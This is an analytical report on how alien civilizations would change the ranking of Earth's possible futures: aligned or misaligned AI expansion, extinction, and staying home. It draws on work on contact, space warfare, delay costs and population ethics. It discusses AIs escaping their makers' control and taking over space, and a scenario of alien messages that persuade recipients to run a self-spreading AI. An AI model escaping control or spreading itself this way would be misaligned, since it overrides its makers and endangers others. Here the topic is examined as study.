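Natural selection, culture and reflection may be poor guides to how aliens would use space if most of the civilizations settling it lost control of their AI. Will Aldred makes this point in a comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. Natural selection favors values that help organisms survive and reproduce, and civilizations prone to nuclear brinkmanship may destroy themselves before they expand. But if alignment is difficult, some of those that expand will be AIs with values their makers never intended. Aldred expects these values to be more random than those of evolved species, which would undo some of the earlier selection.

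So *a* is partly an estimate of what misaligned AI would do. Let *u* be the share of alien space that escaped AIs control, *m* the value they make per unit, and *b* the value made where biological aliens stayed in control. Then

> *a* = (1 − *u*)*b* + *um*.

If Earth's misaligned AI would be about as good as anyone else's, it also makes *m*. The table shows how good misaligned AI must be for its expansion to rank above extinction, if *b* is positive and others would recover 70% of the space.

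| Share of alien space held by escaped AIs | Misaligned AI must do at least this well, compared with aliens in control |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Half | 54% |
| Nine-tenths | 19% |
| All | Any positive value |

Riché ranks misaligned expansion below extinction because aliens may have aligned their AI, but this reason weakens as escaped AIs take a larger share of the space aliens would otherwise use. If they take all of it, that space goes to a misaligned AI whether or not Earth's expands, and Earth's would also use the 30% of the space that nobody else would reach. Misaligned expansion is then better than extinction if such AIs do some good, and worse if they do harm.

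People who expect a misaligned AI to make nothing of value often picture one that turns the universe into paperclips. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* criticizes this as a stereotype. It argues that many people in the effective altruism movement wrongly assume that, without extraordinary efforts at alignment, AIs will have random or alien preferences. A Twitter poll is some evidence that this assumption is common, but not that it is wrong.

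If the stereotype is misleading, *m* could be well above zero. But a conscious AI might deserve moral consideration and still fill galaxies with things that have no value, or with other minds that suffer. People's sympathy for AI systems is therefore poor evidence for a high *m*.

Escaped AIs could be a small share of civilizations and still hold a large share of space, if they expand more readily than others. But an AI that destroys its makers and then breaks down would take none. Nobody has a good estimate of *u*. Someone who thinks alignment will probably fail on Earth should expect it to fail often elsewhere too, unless they have evidence that humans are a special case. Without that evidence, they can't consistently rely on benevolent aliens to make good use of the space we leave.

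*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a related point from Magnus Vinding in 2024, that impartial work on AI safety would plausibly give strong consideration to how our AI might affect agents elsewhere, while work that looks only at human survival, or only at human suffering, probably wouldn't. On the table's figures, that neglect is most serious where *u* is low, since a misaligned AI from Earth would then take space from civilizations that would have used it better.

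### If expansion mostly spreads suffering

Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness may want life from Earth never to spread into space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that even this person should be less opposed to human survival if aliens might settle that space instead. They reason that the values we would hold on reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so those values will overlap more with the values of humanity's descendants than with those of aliens. Since all these civilizations will have powerful tools for shaping the world as they like, they conclude that we should prefer humanity's descendants to shape it.

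Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with two people. Ana expects human expansion to be bad on balance, so she should expect alien expansion to be even worse. Chris expects human expansion to be good, so he might expect alien expansion to be less good, or bad. They conclude that Ana should become considerably less negative about human survival, and Chris moderately less positive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana values human expansion at −1 and alien expansion at −1.2. If aliens would recover 70% of the space, human survival is worth −1 + 0.84 = −0.16 to her, compared with −1 in an empty universe. Suppose that Chris values human expansion at 1 and alien expansion at 0.5. Survival is then worth 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 to him, compared with 1 in an empty universe. Someone who gives each of them an even chance of being right would value survival at zero in an empty universe, but at about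 0.25 if aliens would recover 70% of the space.

This depends on aliens being worse than humans by Ana's standards, and they might just be different. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish values that are parallel to ours, orthogonal to ours (aimed at things we are neutral about), and anti-parallel (finding value exactly where we find disvalue). They argue that the range of possible values is so vast that values unlike ours are much more likely to be orthogonal than anti-parallel. DiGiovanni points out that beings with orthogonal values would tend to create less of what we consider good, but also less of what we consider bad. If Ana puts alien expansion at −0.5, survival is worth −0.65 to her. That offsets Chris's 0.65, so survival is again worth zero to the undecided person.

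Tomasik suggests that humans might even be worse than aliens. Computations inspired by human minds would have a more familiar structure, so they might contain more of what we count as suffering than the mostly unfamiliar machinery an alien civilization might build. But he also thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien civilization, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

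DiGiovanni doesn't expect a big difference between aliens and humans. If evolution tends to make living things care about spreading sentient life, aliens would plausibly run the same risks of great suffering as humans. If impartial concern for others comes from evolved cooperation and rational reflection, they would plausibly also care roughly as much as we do about preventing that suffering. Impartial concern might instead depend on particular cultures, but those cultures may come from economic conditions that other civilizations would share. He adds that disvalue may be simple to produce, so even civilizations with values unlike ours might not create much less of it.

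A lot of suffering might also arise without anyone wanting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to make great numbers of sentient "tools", such as animals raised for food or digital minds built to do work. If the makers are indifferent to these tools, the tools' welfare depends on how such minds feel by default. Evolution may have made animals' suffering more intense than their enjoyment, but nobody knows whether the same would be true of designed minds.

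Brauner and Grosse-Holz think even a little concern for other minds could outweigh the good or bad side effects of creating minds to work. Minds made specifically to be happy would produce far more welfare per unit of resources than working minds would produce by accident. Minds made to suffer would likewise produce far more suffering, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far fewer agents to want them. The value of an alien civilization's future may therefore depend on whether some aliens care about other minds at all, rather than on whether they share human values in detail.

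### When nobody can tell whether the value is positive

Even for a civilization much like ours, it is hard to tell whether its overall value would be positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which humanity as we know it spreads through space, bringing farmed and wild animals with it. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. The square root gives much more weight to small wild animals, whose lives may be mostly bad. The model's other assumptions are also uncertain enough that changing them could reverse the result.

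Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone can't say, even roughly, whether an act's effects are good or bad overall. The effect of cluelessness about *a* on the ranking depends on how someone responds to it. One response is to average over the possibilities anyway. If *a* is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, its average is zero, so neighbors don't affect the comparison. Extinction then ties with a worthless misaligned expansion, as it does in an empty universe.

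Another response is to refuse to average, on the grounds that nothing justifies choosing equal odds over, say, 60/40. If *a* could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, extinction could score anywhere from −0.35 to 0.35. It can't be ranked above or below a misaligned expansion worth 0, so nobody can say whether keeping a misaligned AI out of space would be good or bad. Aligned expansion still ranks first, because its score of 1 is higher than anything in that range.

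Under the similarity hypothesis, if we are uncertain how well aliens would use space, we are also uncertain how well we would. Alien neighbors make our survival matter less, but whether it is good or bad still depends on whether expansion from Earth is good or bad on average, which we can't learn from the existence of neighbors.

DiGiovanni responds to this much uncertainty by working to make future lives better if they exist, rather than trying to change the probability of extinction. That avoids estimating *a*, since neighbors don't change the value of alignment. But it doesn't help someone who has to choose between surviving with a high risk of misalignment and not surviving.

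A civilization that survived could also study its neighbors, or work out what makes minds suffer, before deciding how much space to take. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that the option to decide later against settling space adds only 0.07 if there is a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9. They think it adds so little because the agents who would use it well are mostly those who would have settled space fairly well anyway. A misaligned AI with no concern for suffering would have no reason to use the option.

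## Contact, conflict and trade between expanding civilizations

So far in this report, aliens have mattered only for what they would do with space that Earth's civilization leaves free. They might also meet us or our descendants, and the timing matters a great deal. In early contact, a signal, an artifact or a probe reaches Earth within the next few centuries, while everyone from Earth still lives around the Sun. In late contact, a civilization that began on Earth meets another's frontier after expanding for hundreds of millions of years.

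### Early contact

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) counts anything through which aliens affect humanity as contact, even a signal that nobody answers. It groups the possibilities by how each would affect humans.

| Result for humanity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | Learning that aliens exist; help with science, disease or avoiding catastrophe; an attack that fails and leaves technology behind |
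| Neutral | Aliens who hide, escape our notice or live too far away; aliens who turn out to be dull or a mild nuisance |
| Harmful on purpose | Selfish aliens who attack or enslave us; impartial aliens who think the galaxy would be better without us |
| Harmful by accident | Disease, invasive species, a computer virus, a physics experiment that goes wrong |

They describe more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones, but they don't estimate how likely any of them is, and they warn against reading the count as a forecast.

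Aliens who made contact would probably have far more advanced technology than ours. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so most other civilizations with radio have probably had it much longer, and any that could reach Earth can travel between stars, which we can't. The outcome of contact would therefore depend mostly on what the aliens wanted.

Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish aliens, who value only their own lives or welfare, from universalists, who value the same things wherever they occur. Even universalists might be dangerous, because they might conclude that our resources would support more lives if somebody else had them, or destroy us to protect other civilizations. An expanding civilization is easiest to stop at the start, and our growth is already changing the mix of gases in Earth's atmosphere, which distant astronomers could detect.

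How much aliens would want Earth's resources also depends on how fast they expand. Haqq-Misra and Baum argued that exponential growth may be unsustainable on the scale of a galaxy. If so, the civilizations that last would mostly be slow-growing ones with little need for Earth's resources. But a civilization that expanded as fast as it sustainably could would probably consume everything here. The grabby aliens model instead explains why we see no aliens by placing fast expanders very far away. On either explanation, a fast-expanding civilization is unlikely to reach Earth in the next few centuries.

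Early contact would mostly change the chances of the four outcomes for Earth, since good advice could make aligned expansion more likely and an attack could cause extinction. Extinction by attack would leave less space empty than other kinds of extinction, because the attackers would be close enough to take it. But a civilization that kills its neighbors probably wouldn't use the space well.

### Messages that carry an AI

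Aliens could do harm without travelling. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin (2018) argues that an AI with slow ships could spread faster by radio. Its message would attract attention, explain how to read it, promise something valuable, and persuade the recipients to run a program. That program would be an AI with the sender's goals, and it would use Earth to retransmit the message. Turchin expects messages that copy themselves to outnumber all others, much as spam dominates email. He cites warnings from Carrigan (2006) and Hippke and Learned (2018) that even listening for signals could be dangerous.

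Turchin thinks we are vulnerable only between building computers and building our own advanced AI, a period he places in the first half of this century. He ranks this vulnerability among the biggest risks connected with aliens. He thinks the more familiar risks, invasion and attracting attention with our broadcasts, are tiny.

Turchin asks why hostile aliens within a few hundred light years would not already have reached Earth. The same question applies to anyone sending messages. A civilization that can power a beacon strong enough for strangers to notice could presumably also send probes. If the probes travel close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the message, so the sender gains very little by sending it. If they are slow, the message arrives long before them, but a slowly expanding civilization's territory should be visible from far away, and nobody has seen any. Every planet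 that fell for the message would also become another transmitter, yet nearly 50 years of listening had found no artificial signals when Baum and colleagues wrote.

The argument still holds for a sender that wants to spread, barely travels, and leaves its surroundings looking natural. Such a sender is possible, but we have no particular reason to expect one. If its message succeeded, the result would be much like expansion by a misaligned AI, except that the AI would have been designed elsewhere.

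### Would anyone strike first?

Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* sets out a case for attacking any civilization one finds. The novelist Liu Cixin compares the universe to a dark forest in which every hunter shoots on sight. From a distance, nobody can tell whether strangers are friendly, and less advanced ones may become dangerous before an attack could reach them. Very long-lived beings might take a threat a million years away as seriously as we take one a century away. Even a weak civilization could endanger a strong one by broadcasting the strong one's location to someone stronger still. Lane adds that if just one civilization in the galaxy accepted this argument, all the others would be living in a dark forest too.

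However, Turchin thinks the most rational strategy for a civilization that wants security or resources is to send self-replicating probes in every direction at the highest possible speed, rather than hunt for others. Learning about Earth wouldn't bring those probes here any sooner. Nautilus reports that Janne Korhonen, a Finnish economics student who studies interstellar war, also argued in 2013 that even aliens with vastly superior technology would be very unlikely to attack, partly because their neighbors might join the battle.

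Our survival also suggests that there probably isn't a hostile civilization nearby. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours points out that a civilization controlling a nearby galaxy could probably have vaporized everything on Earth with a laser. Nobody has done so in a billion years. Our survival is weaker evidence against aliens who attack only when they detect technology, because our radio signals have travelled only about a hundred light years.

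### Offense and defense between galaxies

Civilizations that meet late may be much more evenly matched, because if useful technology has a limit and both sides have reached it, the older one no longer has better weapons. Lane doubts that anyone could ever be sure they had reached that limit.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two such civilizations, one using the energy of the whole Milky Way and the other that of the whole Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light. In his talk on the essay, Wiblin goes through the three main weapons.

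A laser attack would arrive without warning, because no signal can outrun the beam. Wiblin says a beam powered by stars across the galaxy could deliver 10³⁵ watts. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which such a beam would deliver in about a millisecond. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit anyway, but habitats that keep changing course could be almost anywhere by then.

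The beam also has to stay narrow. Light of wavelength λ from mirrors spread across a width *D* widens over a distance *L* to a spot about λ*L*/*D* across. Millidge considers targets a few hundred kilometers wide. To focus light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimeter on a 300-kilometer spot in Andromeda, the mirrors would have to span about 80 million kilometers, half the distance from Earth to the Sun, and work as a single mirror. An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds an error of ten orders of magnitude in the optics of Millidge's essay but accepts that the essay's main conclusion may survive. Lasers weaker than Millidge thought would help the defender.

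Projectiles could steer toward their targets as they approached. At 90% of the speed of light, they would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from their launch, so a defender who was watching would have plenty of time to respond. The defender would only have to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.

An invasion fleet has to stop at its destination. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that the attacker can use equipment at home to launch the ships, but the ships must carry fuel for braking, which the attacker also has to accelerate. If braking took nine tons of fuel for each ton of ship, the attacker would have to launch ten tons for every ton that arrived. According to Wiblin, the defender would also be able to see the exhaust for thousands of years.

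Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use up more resources in the war than it could gain by settling what was left of the defender's galaxy. He makes exceptions for attackers who hate the other side enough to attack regardless, and for defenders too young or careless to have prepared.

The exception for young defenders matters because the outermost settlements on a moving frontier are always young. But the layer of vulnerable settlements would be thin. If a settlement needed a million years to prepare and the frontier moved at half the speed of light, only settlements within 500,000 light years of the edge would be unprepared, which is a fifth of the distance between the Milky Way and Andromeda.

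A more serious limitation is that Millidge considers only one galaxy attacking another. A civilization that held a million galaxies could send forces from many of them against a single galaxy on the border, although most of those forces would need hundreds of millions of years to arrive. The defender's advantage is therefore plausible but far from certain.

If defenders do have the advantage, whoever settles a galaxy first can keep it. The estimates of how much space Earth would deny to others relied on this assumption. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill adds that the distribution of galaxies would then change only through trade or gifts. The same advantage would make it hard for outsiders to undo a takeover by a misaligned AI.

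### Borders and bargains

Even when an attack might succeed, both sides could prefer a deal. Suppose two civilizations each value a disputed region at 100. Each has an even chance of winning it in a war, but would lose 20 in the fighting whether or not it won. War is then worth 30 to each on average, so both would prefer any border that gives each side more than 30 of the 100.

Two civilizations could still fail to agree if both overestimate their chances of winning a war, or if one expects the other to break the agreement once it grows stronger. Both problems should be less severe between technologically mature civilizations, since neither is likely to have secret weapons or to be catching up with the other.

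Outsiders probably couldn't do much to enforce a border. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that if someone conquered an inhabited galaxy, neighboring civilizations might need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would rather strengthen its own defenses than go to war. Enforcement would therefore have to be local. This weakens Korhonen's argument that an aggressor should fear its neighbors, and Millidge's similar suggestion that highly visible wars might draw in other civilizations.

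Neighboring civilizations could trade information instead of goods. Lane expects that carrying materials between stars would take more resources than producing them at home, whereas sending information takes few. Neighbors could also trade in how they use their own territory. For example, one might keep part of its space free of something the other considers terrible, in return for a similar favor. Contact would make such promises easier to check than promises between agents who never meet.

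### Harm without conquest

A civilization that is safe from invasion may still be open to threats. An enemy could threaten to destroy whatever the civilization can't move, or to reveal its location to someone more dangerous. If the enemy knows that the civilization cares about suffering wherever it occurs, it could also threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds in its own territory unless the civilization meets its demands. Border defenses wouldn't prevent this, because the harm would happen outside them.

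Suppose an enemy threatens its neighbor and demands 10. The enemy would lose 1 by carrying out the threat, and would do harm that the neighbor counts as 100. If the enemy would follow through, the neighbor loses less in this one case by giving in than by refusing. But if everyone knows that the neighbor never gives in, the enemy gains nothing by making the threat and loses 1 by carrying it out. The danger is that the enemy might not believe the neighbor will refuse, or might carry out the threat anyway to make its next one more credible.

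A humane civilization could be easier to threaten in this way than a misaligned AI that doesn't care what happens elsewhere. The AI might also be more willing to make such threats. Nobody knows how common these threats would be, but someone who gives a lot of weight to suffering should want any successor from Earth to be good at avoiding them.

### What racing does to resources

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) raises the concern that settlers competing for unclaimed space have a reason to spend all the resources they find on their next launch, leaving less for those who arrive later. Turchin suggests that this depletion could protect us, because a wave of AI from Earth would leave an alien wave without the resources it needs to keep replicating.

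A ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light has more than eight times the kinetic energy of the same ship at half the speed of light, but the total energy needed for settlement could still be small. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small craft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the galaxy and to all the galaxies outside it. If so, racing need not waste much unless settlers also compete by sending more and more ships or fight over each system they reach. An agreed border would remove most of the reason to race.

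### What a thousand-year delay would cost

Rivals might seem to give us a reason to hurry, since they take more space while we wait. If the expansion of the universe is ignored, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that Earth starts a time *t* late and both fronts travel at speed *s*. When the two fronts would have met, Earth's is still a distance *st* short. They then close this gap together, each covering half of it, so the border ends up closer to Earth by

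> *st*/2.

If civilizations expand at half the speed of light, a thousand-year delay moves the border 250 light years closer to Earth. If the fronts would otherwise have met 250 million light years from Earth, and rivals surround Earth's territory, its radius shrinks by one part in a million and its volume by three parts in a million.

| Delay | Border moves by | Share of Earth's volume lost |
|---|---|---|
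| 10 years | 2.5 light years | 3 in 100 million |
| 1,000 years | 250 light years | 3 in a million |
| 1 million years | 250,000 light years | 0.3% |
| 10 million years | 2.5 million light years | 3% |

On Ord's figures, a thousand-year delay in an otherwise empty universe would lose about one part in five million of the space a civilization could reach. With rivals, the loss is about 15 times as large, but still tiny. If the rivals would put that space to some good use, less of its value is lost.

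Suppose an AI built now has an even chance of being aligned, and misaligned expansion is worth nothing. A thousand-year wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of alignment by more than about 1.5 in a million. This threshold stays small even if neighbors are closer. In the case for which Hanson and colleagues give detailed numbers, about one civilization in a hundred meets another within 19 million years, when its front has travelled less than ten million light years. Even then, a thousand-year delay would lose less than one part in 10,000.

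A delay of a thousand years would hardly ever decide which civilization matures first, so it is unlikely to be fatal even if attackers have the advantage and the first to mature could destroy the rest. In the same detailed case, the middle half of civilizations start over a period of 5.9 billion years. The chance that any particular rival starts within a given thousand years is less than one in ten million.

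A delay would also leave everyone around one star for longer. Turchin applies earlier work on natural catastrophes by Bostrom and others to waves of alien AI, and considers it unlikely that one would arrive more than once in a billion years. That is a chance of about one in a million over a thousand years. Wiblin thinks people could almost certainly place backup settlements on random orbits around the solar system within that time, which would give some protection without settling the galaxy.

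Dangers on Earth could make waiting much riskier. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic had a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending humanity, the risk over a thousand years would be about one in a thousand, more than 300 times the loss of territory. Competition from rivals in space is therefore almost no reason to hurry AI, unless a more powerful party cares about the timing for its own reasons, as Bostrom suggests a cosmic host might.

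### Which outcomes leave a capable successor?

Aligned expansion would give a successor enough territory to defend itself and bargain, and good reason to leave others alone. The successor could also build limits on aggression into its probes before launch, which would be much easier than restraining distant settlements later.

A misaligned AI that expanded would probably be just as capable of defending itself. It might not attack mature neighbors either. Wiblin observes that an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by converting and guarding its own galaxy than by invading others. That incentive wouldn't protect planets where intelligence was still evolving, because an AI that didn't value later civilizations would have no reason to leave them room.

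Harm to neighbors could lower the rank of misaligned expansion. In the case where aliens and the AI both use space half as well as an aligned civilization would, misaligned expansion scored 0.5 and extinction 0.35. If Earth's territory had ten neighbors of the same size, they would together be worth 5 on the same scale. Misaligned expansion would then rank below extinction if the AI's wars or threats destroyed more than 3% of that value.

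Extinction without a successor leaves nobody to defend Earth's interests, but also nobody from Earth who could attack or threaten anyone.

A civilization that stayed home would have only one star's resources when it eventually met neighbors that might have billions of stars in each of many galaxies. Even with equal technology, its fate would depend on what they wanted, as ours would now. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a similar but nearer danger. Friendly AI controlled by companies, armies or governments might have no mandate to settle space, and could lose to a hostile AI that had used resources there. On a total view, losing one solar system would barely change the value of the future, but for someone who cares only about humans it would be a disaster, and the risk is a good reason to settle at least a few other stars.

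## How distant populations change rankings even if we never affect them

Aliens can change the ranking of Earth's futures even if they never take up space, fight or trade. On some theories of value, how good it is that Earth's descendants exist depends on how well off everyone else is, including beings who died long ago or live too far away for us ever to affect.

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by everyone's total welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by average welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed level *c* from each person's welfare and adds up the results. If *c* is positive, adding a life worth living makes the world worse when that life's welfare is below *c*.

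The total and critical-level theories are separable, which means that beings who exist with the same welfare in both outcomes don't affect which outcome is better. Average utilitarianism isn't separable, so such beings can change how it ranks the outcomes.

### The Egyptology objection

Suppose a couple could have a child who would live well and affect nobody else's welfare. For an average utilitarian, having the child improves the world only if the child's welfare is above the average for everyone who ever lives. The couple would therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit added the example of the Egyptians in 1984.

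One response is to add up the average welfare of each generation, so that the distant past no longer matters. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, argue that distant contemporaries would still matter. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would need to know about the Egyptians of her own day, even though nobody could cross the ocean between them. We would need to know about aliens in distant galaxies. Relativity makes this worse, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant lives are happening at the same time as ours.

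### Adding Earth to a larger population

Suppose that *N* beings exist elsewhere with average welfare *w*, and Earth adds *n* lives with total welfare *W*. The new average is (*Nw* + *W*)/(*N* + *n*), so the average changes by

> (*W* − *nw*)/(*N* + *n*).

The denominator is always positive, so Earth raises the average only if its own average, *W*/*n*, is higher than *w*.

Suppose there are a trillion distant lives at welfare 5, and an aligned expansion would add a billion lives at welfare 4. The added lives are all good, but they lower the average by about 0.001, so the expansion ranks below extinction by average welfare. If the only other lives were the 100 billion or so in Earth's past, with an average welfare of 2, the same expansion would raise the average by about 0.02 and rank above extinction.

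The table gives *W* − *nw*, in billions, for all four outcomes, assuming that the population elsewhere is large and that nobody else would use the space Earth leaves free.

| Outcome | Others average 5 | Others average 2 | Others average 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion (a billion lives at 4) | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Staying home (ten million lives at 4) | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Extinction without a successor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
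| Misaligned expansion (a billion minds at 1) | −4 | −1 | 1 |

If others average 5, extinction ranks first, and staying home beats aligned expansion because staying home adds fewer below-average lives. If they average 2, aligned expansion ranks first again. If they average 0, the misaligned AI's barely happy minds also raise the average, so misaligned expansion comes second. An AI that created no minds would tie with extinction in every column.

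Dropping the assumption about unused space changes little. If the aliens who would settle that space live about as well as other aliens, adding them doesn't change the average. Extinction still scores zero, whether those aliens would take 70% of the space or none of it.

### Why average views start to behave like additive ones

The quantity in the table is also what critical-level utilitarianism would give if the critical level were *w*. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves a general version of this. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better, and an additive one values a world by adding up a separate contribution from each life. The background population is all the beings who exist whatever we choose. If it is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes the same way as critical-level utilitarianism with *c* set at the background average.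 This is because once *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator *N* + *n* is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on the numerator.

How large a distant population must be to change the ranking depends on the options. Suppose that staying home would produce ten billion lives at welfare 10, and expansion would produce 10²⁰ lives at welfare 8. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers staying home. Adding distant beings at welfare 5 lowers the average much more if we stay home, because our population is smaller. With about 6.7 billion of them, fewer than the number of people alive today, both options average about 8. With any more, expansion has the higher average.

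Many other theories behave similarly. Variable-value views, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows, converge on the same critical-level theory. Several egalitarian theories that subtract a penalty for inequality converge on prioritarianism, an additive theory that gives more weight to gains for those who are worse off.

One exception is a theory that gives each life less weight the higher it ranks in welfare, with the weights shrinking geometrically. When the background population is large, this theory can imply that adding one excellent life, just below the best that already exist, makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate. Tarsney and Thomas say this seems crazy to them.

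### How large the background is, and how well off

Earth's past alone contains a large background population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. The whole universe seems to be at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach. If civilizations are spread throughout it, at least 99% of them are out of reach, though we don't know whether any exist.

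The average welfare of all these beings is much harder to estimate. If most of them are small animals that die young, the average is probably close to zero and possibly negative, so average utilitarianism would rank Earth's futures much as total utilitarianism does. If most belong to advanced civilizations, the average could be anywhere from very low to very high. An average utilitarian who expects many flourishing civilizations therefore can't be confident that even a good future for Earth would be better than extinction.

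A large background also affects how extinction compares with the problems of people alive today. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion present people at welfare 1 and a background population with average welfare 0. There is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent a future population of 10¹⁷ at welfare 2. They calculate the exchange rate between present welfare and the risk of catastrophe, and the last column applies that rate to a risk reduction of one in a hundred million.

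| Theory and background | Exchange rate | Sacrifice worth making, as a share of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no background | 2 | 2 in 100 million |
| Average, 10¹³ beings | 4,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Average, 10²⁰ beings | 20 million | 20% |
| Critical-level (*c* = 0), any background | 20 million | 20% |

The future population can't raise the average above 2 if there is no background population, however large the future population is, but with a large background each extra life at welfare 2 raises the average a little further. The background also dilutes any benefit to people alive now. Even so, average utilitarians have reason to plan for an empty universe, because that is where Earth affects the average most.

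### Leaving out whatever we can't affect

An average utilitarian might try to avoid this by averaging only over beings in our future light cone, the part of space and time that we could affect. This would exclude the Egyptians and the unreachable aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that it abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It also gives people who hold the same theory conflicting aims.

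Suppose that Ann and Ben each want to maximize average welfare, leaving out lives that ended before they act. Ann must create either one life at welfare 0, which ends before Ben acts, or one at −1, which begins when he acts. Ben will create either three lives at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the life at 0, Ben leaves it out and creates the one at 6, so the average for Ann is 3. If she creates the life at −1, Ben has to include it, so he creates the three at 5, and the average for both is 3.5. Ann therefore creates the life at −1. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome, because it averages 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

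The restriction might not remove the background population, because most human choices will barely change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century. At least a trillion of those animals will be mammals. Tarsney and Thomas also consider giving simpler animals less weight, but past mammals are still equivalent to about 10¹³ humans when weighted by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons.

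### If the universe is infinite

So far the background has been finite. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom considers a universe that contains infinite amounts of good and bad. We can affect only a finite amount of either, and in standard arithmetic, adding a finite number to an infinite one changes nothing. The entry *Infinities in ethics* gives the example of saving the whales when there are infinitely many whales whether you save them or not. Total utilitarianism then seems to rank all four of Earth's outcomes equally. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) write in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that none of our options would be better than any other.

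The simplest repair is to ignore what two outcomes share and add up only the differences. Aligned expansion and extinction differ only in the region Earth could reach, so they rank as they would if nothing existed outside it. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds have this result, as long as our predictable effects are finite. They probably are, and *On infinite ethics* cites the speed of light and entropy as reasons. But physics doesn't entirely rule out infinite effects, and Tarsney and Wilkinson say this possibility creates substantial unsolved problems. If an infinite good outweighs every finite one, someone might have to sacrifice everything for a minuscule chance of it. Bostrom calls this fanaticism and lists it among the side effects of attempted repairs.

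Another repair is to add up welfare inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. One outcome is better if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This method can compare a universe where everyone has welfare 2 with one where everyone has welfare 1, even though the difference between them is infinite. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) lists several problems with it. The sphere needs a center, many pairs of outcomes remain unranked, and the method doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. It also makes location matter too much, since moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together could justify adding any finite number of miserable ones. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* adds that relativity creates a further, similarly severe problem for the proposed repairs.

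A third approach gives each location a weight, with all the weights adding up to one. If the first civilization on a list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the weighted total stays finite as long as welfare per civilization has a limit. But the forty-first civilization then counts for less than a trillionth as much as the first because of its place on the list. This conflicts with the view that equal welfare matters equally wherever it occurs, and no ordering of the list is obviously right.

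Another option is to use hyperreal numbers, a system in which adding a finite amount to an infinite quantity makes it slightly larger. But if successive generations have welfare +1, −2, +3, −4 and so on, the running total goes 1, −1, 2, −2 and never settles. According to Forethought, the hyperreal value of this world is either enormously positive or enormously negative, depending on an arbitrary technical choice.

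Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an infinite background population should make average views agree exactly with their additive counterparts, but the background average may not be well defined. Suppose that infinitely many aliens have welfare 5 and infinitely many have welfare 1. Counting them alternately gives an average of 3, while counting two at welfare 5 for each one at welfare 1 gives about 3.7. Adding Earth lives at welfare 3.5 would improve the world under the first order and make it worse under the second. Without a reason to prefer one order, an average utilitarian can't say whether aligned expansion is better than extinction.

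### If variety matters

A very large universe may contain many lives much like ours. MacAskill's paper for Forethought, which draws on joint work with Tarsney, proposes that near-duplicates of a good experience add less and less value. One argument is that a world filled with copies of the best life seems worse than one with a wide range of excellent lives. Another is that most people offered an extremely long life would choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly reliving the best one, even if they would never get bored. *The Reified Referent* replies that variety may be valuable only for what it leads to, such as exploration.

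On this view, each experience adds its welfare to its own type and to similar types. The value of each type rises with the welfare that has accumulated there, *x*, but levels off. In Forethought's simplified version, it is

> *x*/(*x* + 1).

If distant aliens have already contributed 3 to some type of experience, its value is 0.75. If Earth contributes another 3, the value rises to about 0.86. Earth has then added about 0.11 of value, a seventh of what it would have added if nobody else had had such experiences. A misaligned AI that contributed only 1 to a type that nobody else had touched would add 0.5. Misaligned expansion could then rank above an aligned expansion that was three times as happy but produced experiences that aliens had already had.

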